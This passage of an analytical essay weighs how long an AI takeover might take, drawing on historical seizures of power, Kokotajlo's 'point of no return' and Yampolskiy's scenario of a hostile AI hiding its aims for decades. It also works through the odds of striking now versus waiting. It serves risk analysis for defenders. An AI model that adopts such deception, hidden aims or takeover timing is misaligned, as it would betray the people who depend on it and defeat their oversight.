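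Attempts to create an opening have had mixed results. Pizarro invited Atahualpa into an ambush and waited only a day. The Taliban helped bring about the American withdrawal by negotiating, but it still took more than a year. Yoon's drones failed to provoke North Korea. In Venezuela, the United States tried a $50 million bounty, a naval build-up and a blockade of oil tankers, and Maduro still refused to leave. The United States then created an opening by force, but this took 137 days of preparation.

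History can't settle the third premise, because it includes only plans that people could think of and carry out. An AI that already ran much of an army's equipment would have options that nobody in the six cases had. The critic's argument is most plausible for an AI in that position, and for the kind of digital work where Luuk expects fast tests and no approvals. But an AI would first have to get into such a position, which could involve a long wait.

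The cases give most reason to doubt the fourth premise, since the July rising in Petrograd and the Taliban's 2015 attack on Kunduz both failed. But these examples are biased, because both appear here on account of the same groups later succeeding more slowly. A group whose first quick attempt succeeded would have no slower success to compare it with.

The objection is right that a slow historical plan doesn't rule out a fast one, but an AI with a short horizon can use only the fast plans. Suppose a three-year plan has a 60% chance of success and a one-month plan has a 5% chance. An AI that cares only about the next year must choose between the 5% chance and whatever it can get peacefully, which may well be better. A short horizon can therefore make a takeover less attractive without making it impossible.

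### Defenders with AI

Defenders could use AI too, which would make waiting more dangerous for the attacker. At the lower of Forethought's speeds, a defender's AI could do 30 days of thinking in one day. It could do 120 days of thinking in the four days that US forces waited because of clouds, and 480 days of thinking in the 16 days that William first waited for an east wind.

In several cases, the defenders wasted the time they had. The day before Kabul fell, General Alizai presented his plan to rebuild the Afghan army. An AI could have drafted such a plan in the spring, when the army still held every provincial capital, although President Ghani would have had to keep his commanders in place long enough to carry it out.

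More thinking would have helped Maduro less. He could see the American fleet gathering for months, and in November his government announced a "massive" mobilisation of troops and volunteers for two days of exercises, as Finley and colleagues record. During the raid his defenders hit a helicopter and wounded a few Americans, but killed none. He had plenty of warning but too little force to act on it. AI would help defenders most where they have the strength to resist but are slow to organise it, provided that the AI actually serves them.

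### When control is lost

Kokotajlo argues that people who want to prevent an AI takeover should worry more about the "point of no return", after which they can do little to change the outcome, than about the day of the takeover, which could come years later. In one of his examples, an extremely capable AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and other groups are about to build their own. In another, weaker systems have become so profitable that nobody can slow their development. In a third, AI-driven persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously.

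Settled control is similar to Kokotajlo's idea because both depend on when an outcome becomes irreversible, not on who occupies the seat of government. But in the six cases, control was settled after the capital fell, sometimes years after, whereas Kokotajlo expects the decisive moment to come before any visible takeover. Afghanistan is the closest to what he describes, because the fall of Kabul may have become very hard to prevent well before August 2021.

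The timing of the point of no return matters more for the defenders than for the AI's planning horizon. The AI has to care about what happens until it can use its power, even if its opponents lose their last good chance to stop it earlier. If that chance passes one year into a two-year takeover, the AI still needs a horizon of at least two years, but people have only one year to stop it. A long takeover may therefore give less warning than its length suggests.

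An AI might also delay seizing power on purpose. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a hostile AI could hide its aims for decades while people came to depend on it for infrastructure, security and important decisions. It wouldn't age, so a delay that would ruin a human conspirator might do it little harm. By the time it acted openly, people would have almost no means of resisting.

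The main difficulty with waiting is that an AI could lose its opportunity to its developers or to a rival AI. If the risk is 5% a year, the AI has only about a 36% chance of still having the opportunity after 20 years. If its chance of success today is 30%, waiting 20 years improves its overall chance only if a later attempt would succeed more than 84% of the time (0.30/0.358). At a yearly risk of 1%, the later attempt would need only about a 37% chance. Yampolskiy's scenario is therefore most plausible for an AI that nobody suspects and that has no serious rivals.

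Such an AI would need to plan decades ahead. Running for a long time doesn't guarantee that it would, since a system could run for a century with no goal beyond finishing each day's work.
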